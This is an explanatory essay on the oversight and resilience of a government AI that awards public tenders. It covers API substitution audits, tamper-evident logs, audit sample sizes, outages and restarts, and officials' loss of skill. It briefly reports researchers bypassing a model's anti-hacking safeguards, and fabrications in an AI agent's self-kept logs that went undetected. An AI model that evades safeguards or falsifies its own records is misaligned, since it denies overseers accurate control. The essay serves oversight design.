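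A government that rents its model can compare the model's answers with those of a reference copy, if it can get one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that the test questions must look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider that recognised them could send them to the genuine model.

These comparisons are improving but still miss small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports an experiment in which an earlier test did no better than chance when a substitute model supplied 20 per cent of the answers. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for such differences and can detect a substitute that supplies 10 per cent of answers, using a few hundred requests. But in the hypothetical country, 10 per cent of awards is 200 a month, and someone selling 20 a month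 would be far below that level.

### Logs and complaints

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes such a system, points out that a person who controls the storage could recalculate the whole chain after making a change. To prevent this, the operator has to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outside body. Even then, the log proves only that nobody has changed its entries, not that they were true or complete.

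*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into an AI agent's records. Hash-chaining the log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. An agency in AKSHI's position should therefore not keep the only log of its own AI. An outside log would show that an administrator had added a line about experience with a certain type of steel, but somebody would still have to read the line and realise whom it helped.

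Complaints need no special technology, and they helped expose both of Anthropic's faults. But people can only complain about what they know. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) found that the agency running the federal marketplace does not tell consumers about everything insurance brokers do to their records. Even so, complaints tied to confirmed cases of brokers enrolling people or switching their plans without permission rose more than fourfold from 2023 to 2025. This is a clear warning, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from more abuse and how much from more people noticing it.

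A losing bidder at least knows that it lost, but a company that wins unfairly won't complain, and neither will a taxpayer whom a corrupted system wrongly spares from an audit. Complaining can also be dangerous, as it allegedly was for the Albanian businessman whose kidnappers wanted him to drop his appeals.

### Deciding a random sample again

The most thorough check is to have people decide some cases again from the original documents. American unemployment insurance has worked this way for decades. Each week, states draw random samples of claims, and investigators reconstruct each case using information from claimants, employers and others. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets the yearly sample at 360 paid claims in each of the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 in each of the others. States also check 150 cases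 for each of three types of denial, so that the programme finds people who were wrongly refused benefits as well as people who got money they shouldn't have.

*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) calculates how large a sample an election audit needs, and the same mathematics applies to how many tenders the hypothetical country would have to check. If a fraction *f* of awards are altered, the chance that one randomly chosen award is clean is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all *t* awards in a sample are clean is (1 − *f*)^*t*. By Rivest's "Rule of Three", a sample large enough to contain three altered awards on average has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

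If 1 per cent of awards are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1 per cent are altered, the chance falls to 26 per cent (1 − 0.999^300), and raising it to 95 per cent again requires a sample of about 3,000.

Those figures assume a very large caseload. With only 2,000 awards, the sample can be somewhat smaller if no award is picked twice. Rivest's formula for the sample size is *n*(1 − e^(−3/*b*)), where *n* is the number of awards, *b* is the number altered and e is about 2.718. To detect the tampering, the country must check 279 awards if 20 were altered that month, and 1,554 if only two were.

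At the old pace of 20 tenders per official per month, checking 279 would occupy 14 of the 20 remaining officials. Checking 1,554 would take 78 officials, and the whole office once had a hundred. The country could instead check 300 a month over a longer period. If two awards a month were altered, officials would need about ten months to have a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one, and by then the government would have signed about 20 corrupt contracts.

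A clean sample also doesn't rule out corruption. If officials check 300 awards and find none altered, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all awards are altered, but that could still be as many as 19 a month.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These figures assume that an auditor who looks at an altered award will recognise it. Rivest acknowledges that the calculation treats the check as "always correct". That is a reasonable simplification for elections, where officials can recount paper ballots, but even recounts are imperfect. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, cite New Hampshire recounts that typically differed from the machine count by 0.5 to 1 per cent, so tampering on that scale might pass as normal.

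A tender has no equivalent of a paper ballot to check the result against. If the AI scores company B at 72 and an auditor scores it at 66, the cause could be corruption or an honest difference of opinion. Suppose 1 per cent of awards are altered and auditors recognise only one in five of the altered awards they examine. A sample of 300 awards would then have a 45 per cent chance of exposing the tampering, compared with 95 per cent if auditors recognised every altered award. They would need to examine about 1,500 awards to reach 95 per cent.

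False alarms make corruption harder to notice. If careful auditors would disagree with an honest AI in 5 per cent of cases, a sample of 300 will produce about 15 innocent disagreements. Three altered awards would raise the total to 18, well within the normal variation between samples. Real audits have the same difficulty. The European Union's auditors estimated that 3.6 per cent of its 2024 spending was in error, with a range of 2.6 to 4.6 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Annual audit of errors in EU spending starts discharge procedure*. If deliberate tampering added a tenth of a percentage point, that estimate would not reveal it.

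Auditors may learn more from the pattern of disagreements than from their number. Honest differences of opinion should favour different companies, so it is suspicious if most of the 18 favour company B, even if no single case proves anything. For this to work, the auditors have to score the bids before they see the AI's scores, which might sway them. Someone outside the agency should also draw the sample after the awards are final, so that an attacker can't keep the altered awards out of it.

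Simple random sampling is also weak because it gives an order for desks and a contract for a bridge the same chance of being checked. Someone who wants only the bridge contract has to alter one award in 2,000, and a sample of 300 has a 15 per cent chance of including it. Voting districts also vary in size, and Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, call the large ones "juicier targets". Giving these districts a higher chance of selection cut the number of votes auditors had to count, sometimes to a half or a third.

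Suppose 40 of the country's 2,000 tenders are very large. Auditors could check all 40 and draw the other 260 cases at random from the rest. They would then be certain to check the bridge. If 1 per cent of the smaller awards were altered, the sample would still have a 94 per cent chance of including one. The auditors would need more time, because a bridge bid takes longer to assess than an order for desks. A fixed cut-off would also tempt an attacker to split a big contract into pieces just below it, so it would be safer to raise the chance of a check steadily with the contract's value.

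## What happens when it is switched off?

If auditors find that someone has altered awards, the hypothetical country may have to switch off its AI until it knows how the person did it. The AI can also stop when nobody in the government wants it to. Either way, about 67 tenders a day start to pile up, and how long this continues depends largely on why the AI stopped.

| Cause | Who can bring the system back | A backup that helps | When that backup fails |
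|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | Engineers | A spare machine running the same software | The fault is in the software, so the spare has it too |
| Attack or physical destruction | Engineers, once they have removed the intruder or replaced the equipment | A copy of the system and its data in another city, off the network | The copy is out of date, or dates from after the break-in |
| Withdrawal by the supplier | The supplier | A long notice period in the contract | The supplier goes bankrupt, or the law forbids it to carry on |
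| Legal or political order | The government or court that gave the order | A replacement that the order does not cover | A later order covers the replacement as well |

Preparing for one cause of a shutdown does little to protect against the others. A government could run its AI in ten data centres in ten cities and survive almost any fire, but if all ten use the same supplier's model, one letter to that supplier can stop them all. A contract with a second supplier might keep the AI running in that case, but it won't restore records lost in a fire.

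South Korea lost government records on 26 September 2025, when lithium-ion batteries caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon. The interior ministry first counted 647 government systems offline and later raised the figure to 709. The fire destroyed 96 of them, including G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working files. G-Drive held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building, because officials considered it too large to copy. The personnel ministry, which had told its staff to keep all their work there, suffered most. Some of the other systems came back within days, but the full recovery took months.

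A similar fire in the hypothetical country would probably not destroy the model, since its developer has other copies. But the month's bids, the scores already given and the log of who changed the instructions might exist nowhere else.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The most instructive case so far of a model going offline involved both a government order and a withdrawal by the supplier. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

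At 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the order was a misunderstanding, but complied.

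The directive allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive took effect immediately and there was no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The model last answered just before 9.58 pm and was unavailable by 9.59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The error message told users to switch to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model.

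All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Some organisations also kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that the company had shared with a limited group since April. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two American companies that kept access, Dragos and Cisco. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join the same programme, but Anthropic now told it that it would not get access.

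Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) also lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although one of its two anonymous sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026) had reported that the preview version at the NSA was probably unaffected. But an official told a journalist at The Economist that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos because their permission came through the early-access programme. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to systems it was evaluating, according to TechSpot. How these teams carried on in the meantime is not public.

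Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 restricted, Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access this way, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

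Fable 5 was slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, sending them to Opus 4.8 instead. This is a nuisance for a programmer, but an operator whose AI settles tenders would have to test the system again before trusting it to award contracts.

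The damage was probably small, mainly because the models were three days old. Forrester's *Total Recall* says most companies had not yet built them into their products, though Capacity reports that some developers found automated work frozen partway through. Organisations whose software automatically switches to the newest model were more exposed. If the directive had come after a year of use, far more work would have depended on the models' answers. A guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known American export control on a specific frontier model.

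Such an order is a greater risk for a foreign government than for the American government. American agencies lost access as a side effect, and some regained it within two weeks. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If Albania's AI minister does run on OpenAI's models, a similar directive against OpenAI would bar practically every official in Tirana from using them because of their nationality. Such a directive is plausible, since OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models the same month at the administration's request.

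### What 99.9 per cent leaves out

Suppliers usually promise availability as a percentage. Engineers calculate it from the mean time between failures (MTBF), here the average time a system runs before it fails, and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

A system that runs for 999 hours on average and then takes one hour to repair has an availability of 999 ÷ 1,000, or 99.9 per cent. A year has 8,760 hours, so the system would be offline for about 8.8 hours a year.

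Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days, or 432 hours. A system that depended on it and otherwise ran perfectly would have been available for about 95 per cent of the year (8,328 of 8,760 hours). A 99.9 per cent availability target allows about 8.8 hours offline a year, so 432 hours would use up about 49 years' allowance. In the hypothetical country, 18 days without the AI would leave about 1,200 tenders waiting.

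The formula works well for faults that recur often enough to have an average. Spare parts and practised engineers shorten the repair time, and better equipment lengthens the time between failures. Neither helps against an export directive, because restoring service means persuading a government department to change its mind. A single example is also too few to calculate a meaningful average interval between such orders. A supplier can therefore promise 99.9 per cent in good faith, based on its record with technical faults, without having considered this risk.

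The percentage also doesn't show when the failures happen. Spread evenly over the year, 8.8 hours of downtime comes to 86 seconds a day, which hardly anyone would notice. But a single outage of that length on the day a large tender closes could shut out every company that left its bid to the last afternoon.

To award a contract, the country needs the AI, the login service its officials use and the company register that the AI consults. If each is available 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all three are working only 99.7 per cent of the time (0.999^3). The system is then offline for about 26 hours a year, three times the downtime each supplier's promise allows.

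### An order to the users

Earlier, on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, although it still worked. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Most agencies had to stop immediately, but PBS reports that the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already built into its military platforms. The General Services Administration says it removed Anthropic from the government's main purchasing schedule and from a shared platform where agencies test AI models.

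The civilian agencies whose experience is known seem to have coped well. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been using Anthropic's products to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved to alternatives easily. The State Department had designed its internal chatbot, StateChat, to work with several models, which made the change simpler. But the training data for its new model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the data for the Claude model it replaced, according to Defense One (2026).

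Diplomats who use a chatbot to help with drafts can tolerate a change of model. But if the hypothetical country changed models overnight, its AI might score the next day's bids differently for reasons nobody had examined. The change would avoid an availability failure but might cause an integrity failure.

Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the ban and a related decision that labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the Pentagon free to choose other AI suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August Lin ruled the label unlawful, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported, and also blocked the government-wide ban.

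But the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a risk under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The second law defines supply-chain risk more broadly and does not require an adversary with hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The ban on civilian agencies is blocked for now, but the Pentagon can still exclude the company from its contracts.

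A court can undo an order to stop using an AI, but too slowly to be a good backup. The first ruling took four weeks and the August ruling took six months, and agencies had to keep working in the meantime.

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court's majority on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. That is a sensible worry for anyone who depends on a supplier with its own rules. But when parts of the NSA, a Pentagon agency, lost Mythos 5 in June, the cause was an order from their own government.

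### How public bodies coped in November 2026

A series of outages in November 2026 had more ordinary causes, as far as anyone has established. Neither these outages nor the Korean fire involved the failure of a governing AI, and no government is known to have been using Fable 5 to make decisions. These cases are useful because public bodies suddenly had to manage without systems they relied on, and did so in quite different ways.

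Microsoft 365, which many organisations use for email, failed for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November. Microsoft blamed a hidden software defect. Brazil's courts could still run, but lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. The National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines nationwide for both days, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*. In New Zealand, people in Hamilton could not pay the city council online but could still pay at the counter. NHS Supply Chain, which supplies English hospitals, had delays to incoming orders, but its warehouses and lorries kept working and its staff telephoned customers.

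On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for four and a half hours, the longest halt since the attacks of September 2001. Officials offered several explanations, including an overloaded network and a newly installed router. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that four days later the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said officials were still unclear about the root cause, but he ruled out the agency's new AI tool.

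On 17 November the NSA's classified internal network failed during maintenance. The agency described a "temporary degradation" and said its most important functions had kept running, which outsiders cannot check. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed a software patch meant to fix a flaw that AI had helped to find. Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) quotes him as saying that systems were being upgraded and "not coming back as expected". He also said that handovers from one system to another were going wrong, which is one way a backup that works on paper can fail when it is needed.

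The harm from each outage depended mostly on whether the work could wait and whether the institution had kept another way to do it. Brazil's judges could give lawyers two more days with little harm. Hamilton still had staff who knew how to take payments at a counter. The aviation authority could prevent danger only by stopping everything, which stranded passengers.

A governing AI would face all three situations. The government could extend the deadline for the bridge tender, as the Brazilian council did for court filings, if procurement law allowed it. A family cannot wait 18 days for its housing benefit, so the benefit office needs something like Hamilton's counter and staff who can still assess a claim. Freezing every decision can also do harm, because a bridge in bad repair gets worse and an applicant without a permit cannot build.

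The Brazilian case also shows that an outage can start in a part nobody thinks of as important. The hypothetical country's AI might be working perfectly while no official can log in to approve an award, because the login codes are sent by email and the email system is down.

### The danger at restart

Microsoft had begun restoring its services by 13 November, but Hamilton kept its online counters closed over the weekend. The council checked and reopened them one at a time, and all were working by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. This caution was sensible, because a supplier can report that its service is running again without knowing which of its customers' transactions went through.

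Suppose the AI chose company A to build a bridge and sent the award just before the system stopped. The contract office received the message, but its confirmation never reached the AI, so the AI's record still lists the award as pending. On restart, the AI may make the award again. If the operator has changed the model, it may pick company B, and two companies will then hold award letters for the same bridge.

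The opposite error is just as possible and harder to spot. The AI may have recorded the award as sent when the message never went out. Company A then waits for a contract that nobody is preparing, and officials won't find the award on any list of unfinished work.

Eurasia Review describes a hospital whose purchasing agent loses its connection just after ordering supplies. If the agent repeats the order when it reconnects, the hospital may get two shipments. If the hospital forbids all retries, it may run short when an order fails. Someone has to check with the supplier whether the order went through, and in the example a staff member does so by telephone.

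Engineers reduce this risk by making actions idempotent, which means that repeating one has no further effect. The AI gives every award a unique number, and the contract office's software ignores any number it has already processed. This works only if the AI reuses the original number when it tries again and the office keeps old numbers for longer than the outage. If the office deletes them after a week, its software won't recognize a repeated award after an 18-day outage. Approvals can also go out of date, because an official who approved spending on 12 June may no longer have the money on 1 July.

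A cautious operator would restore the AI's powers gradually. At first the system could only read, while staff compared its log with the contract office's records and asked bidders about any mismatch. Next it could score the waiting bids without sending anything out. Last, it could issue awards again, starting with small ones that are easy to reverse. This would be slow, and with 1,200 tenders waiting, ministers would press for all the awards to go out at once, before auditors had looked at any of them.

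The staff in charge also need access that does not depend on whatever failed. Eurasia Review warns that if the agent, the override and the backup application all rely on one login service, a failure of that service will make all three unreachable. Staff could then be unable to restrain the AI in the first minutes after it reconnects, when it is most likely to repeat an action.

After an attack, the operator also has to decide which copy to restore. The newest backup has the most complete records, but if the intruder got in ten days before anyone noticed, that backup may contain the intruder's changes. Restoring a copy from before the break-in removes those changes but also loses the record of about 670 decisions. Staff would have to reconstruct that record from the contract office's files and the bidders' letters, without assuming the decisions were honest.

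## Can people take over its work?

While engineers decide which copy of the AI to restore, companies in the hypothetical country keep bidding for public contracts, and someone has to choose between them. The obvious candidates are the 20 officials who remain from the old office of a hundred. To be ready to take over, the office needs enough people, the skill to judge bids, knowledge of where each open case stands, access to records and tools, and legal authority to award contracts. It needs all five, because even a hundred experts couldn't award a contract without the authority to sign it.

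Automation tends to erode all five, and the better it works, the faster it erodes them. When a system rarely fails, a finance ministry has little reason to pay for people who could replace it.

### Enough people

Staff are usually cut first, because saving on salaries is often one reason for buying the system. At the old pace, the 20 officials can settle only 400 of the month's 2,000 tenders, so the backlog grows by 1,600 a month. If the AI stayed off for 18 days, as Fable 5 did, they would settle 240 of the 1,200 tenders that arrived, leaving 960 waiting.

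Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the officials have nothing else to do. If an intruder had been in the system for ten days, the officials would also have to recheck about 670 of the AI's decisions. If checking an old award takes a quarter as long as making a new one, this would use up about two-fifths of a month's capacity. The estimate also assumes each official settles 20 tenders a month, which is the pace of people who did the work every day. At half that pace, the office would settle 200 a month, a tenth of the load.

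Overtime helps a little, and recruiting 80 more officials takes months. Reducing the work may be quicker. If half the tenders are for renewing existing contracts, and the law lets those contracts continue for a while, the officials have only 1,000 tenders a month to handle and can settle two-fifths of them.

The rest have to wait, so the country needs a rule for which tenders go first. First come, first served is easy to check, but may put an order for desks ahead of a bridge repair. Starting with the 40 very large tenders protects the most money, but if each takes as long as five ordinary ones, they fill half the month and the office settles only 240 tenders in all. Ranking tenders by the harm a delay would do makes more sense, since a hospital's insulin matters more than its office chairs. But someone has to judge the harm, and a waiting company has a reason to bribe that person. The best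 rule is probably to list the urgent categories in advance and draw lots within each.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The loss of skill is slower and harder to notice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people who run chemical plants or fly airliners can become less able to take over as automation improves.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designer didn't know how to automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. But people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

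Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Written procedures can't cover everything either, so employers who train operators to follow instructions also rely on them to think for themselves when no instruction applies. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

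Operators may sense the danger themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual control.

Some failures at a chemical plant leave only seconds to respond, whereas a tender can usually wait a day, and Bainbridge accepts that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. But officials in a tender office get slower feedback than plant operators. An operator who makes a mistake soon sees the temperature swing, while an official who picks the wrong company to repair a bridge may not find out for years. Officials who are out of practice will therefore find it harder to relearn the work by doing it.

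### Pilots and doctors

Some of the best evidence comes from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with and without its automatic systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, and all had trained to fly by hand. Only two still practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot how to steer turned off, but most handled the controls well.

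The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. None of the 16 practised navigating without the flight computer, and when they had to do it, only one finished without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which a pilot must break off a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. The researchers also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and switched off the automatic warnings. All 16 noticed that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed from their assigned height.

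Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they began using automation, so the results don't measure how much skill they had lost. But the pilots did worse at navigating than at handling the controls, and judging bids is more like navigating.

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detection tool. They compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before and 22.4 per cent after, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.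 *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the counts as 226 of 795 and 145 of 648. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true drop could be anything from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Critics object that the two groups of patients were different. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured, but others may remain. The change in the share of women cannot explain the drop. By Zhou's figures, women made up 62 per cent of patients before and 55 per cent after, and since men are more likely to have adenomas, this should have raised the later rate. A more serious objection is that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. If the doctors were more hurried in the later months, the AI may not have caused the drop.

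*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) repeats another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is a good one for advanced adenomas, which the doctors found at almost exactly the same rate as before. It is weaker for the average number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop was about as steep as the drop in the main measure and only narrowly missed statistical significance.

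Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accept the result but interpret it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less when a tool does it reliably and give more attention to other things. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish team replied that it had meant its study to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

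A larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more was 29.7 per cent before the AI, 31.5 per cent with it and 30.0 per cent after its removal. Of the six experienced doctors, three did better at the end than at the start and three did worse.

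The two results may be compatible. When researchers measured their work without AI, the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors have worked without AI for a while. If so, the Polish figure may be a better guide to the first days of an outage. The Norwegian average covers more than a hundred unaided examinations per doctor, so a bad first week might not show in it. The AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

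A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection without AI held steady. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring sign, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors naturally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

### What happens when researchers take the AI away

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from other changes, though most last minutes or weeks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid people online to solve fraction problems. Their second fraction experiment was better controlled than the first. They analysed results from 585 people, about half of whom could ask GPT-5 for help with 11 problems. Everyone then tried three more problems without AI. People who had been given the AI earlier got 71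 per cent right, compared with 77 per cent for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers got 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent.

The whole session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to do fractions. More likely, the people with AI had missed some practice or lost patience when the help was taken away. An official might well lose patience too on the first morning of an outage, but that is a different problem from losing the skill.

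In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some of them could buy hints from a simulated AI. People with cheap hints improved less than people with none, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. Among people who used the hints, performance with the AI overstated how well they would later do alone, so an agency shouldn't judge its reserve staff by their work while the system is running.

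In other experiments, AI help did no harm or even improved learning. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers gave 75 students early access to AI help with mathematical proofs and made 78 others wait. On the next exam, taken without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, which was not a significant difference. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), AI access raised unaided test scores, and a smaller gain remained a week later. According to Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the gains were concentrated among people who had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

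How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal, and designers can influence it. Fan describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which an ordinary chatbot raised scores in maths practice by 48 per cent but lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and did no detectable harm to exam scores. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in which the AI gave full answers on request, but some participants saw regular messages about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the odds of success in a later test without help by about half. Offering points for working without help made no detectable difference.

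An AI that names the winner of a tender leaves officials no such choice. They could still use hints if the office had each of them score a few real bids before seeing the AI's answer.

Fan distinguishes between people who use a skill they already have and people who are still forming one. This distinction explains some of the disagreement between studies. Most of the experiments test learners, so they are a better guide to the recruits who join the tender office after the AI arrives than to the 20 officials who used to do the work. The closest evidence for those officials comes from the studies of pilots and doctors. It is mixed, and nobody in any of the studies had spent ten years without deciding a case.

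Research on calculators also gives some reason to doubt that relying on AI erodes people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. They add that generative AI might be different because it composes answers as well as calculating, but they say this hypothesis has little support so far.

### Open cases, records and the power to sign

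Skilled officials also need to know where each case stands. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the old tender office, each official knew 20 cases well, but now 2,000 are open and nobody knows any of them. One bidder is waiting for an answer about the steel, another has appealed, and a third has withdrawn. At ten minutes a file, all 20 officials would need about two working days just to sort the cases by urgency.

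Officials may not be able to read the files at all. Companies that know a machine will read their bids have no reason to keep them short, so a bid that once ran to 40 pages may now run to 900. The office may also have thrown out its old scoring forms and stopped paying for the search tool its staff used. The officials would then struggle to find what they need, as Amazon's warehouse workers would without their algorithm. Bainbridge proposed that plants keep their most important readings on directly wired displays that would still work without the computer. A tender office might similarly save a plain-language list of its open cases every night on a machine that doesn't share the AI's network or login.

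Legal authority is the easiest of the five to forget, since nobody needs it while the AI is working. A law that lets the system award contracts may leave officials with no power to do so, or give that power to a post that the government has since abolished. Companies that lose bids could then challenge every award officials make. This problem doesn't arise where officials still formally make the decisions, as in Albania. Elsewhere, legislators can solve it with a simple clause that returns the power to named posts when the system is off, but they have to pass it before an outage.

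### When people have coped

People have sometimes managed well without their computers. On 14 May 2021 criminals attacked Ireland's public health service with ransomware, which scrambles an organisation's files until it pays for a key. The service shut down all its computer systems, and staff went back to pen and paper. This was easier because many hospitals had never fully given up paper charts. Emergency care continued, though hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments. The criminals released a key within a week, but full recovery took about four months. An independent review found that the service had been poorly prepared for such an attack.

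After a ransomware attack in March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro switched some of its production to manual operation. Retired workers came back to help run the plants the old way.

Call-centre workers also coped when their AI assistant went down. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), they handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got the assistant, presumably because they had learned from it.

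These cases suggest that people can cope with short outages, but they don't show that people could replace a governing AI after years of relying on it. Before the outages, Irish doctors still diagnosed patients every day, because their computers mostly stored and carried information. The call-centre workers still dealt with customers. Norsk Hydro is a closer comparison, since some of the knowledge it needed had left with retired workers, but it could ask them to come back. A tender office could do the same for a few years by keeping a list of former officials willing to return.

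### An early outage and a late one

The age of the automation therefore matters as much as the length of the outage. Suppose that one in ten of the 20 experienced officials leaves each year, and that their replacements have never judged a bid. About 12 experienced officials remain after five years and seven after ten. If only experienced people can decide cases, and they still work at the old pace, the office can settle this many tenders:

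| Length of outage | Tenders that arrive | Settled if the AI is new | Settled after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 200 | 40 | 14 |
| 18 days | 1,200 | 240 | 84 |
| 6 months | 12,000 | 2,400 | 840 |

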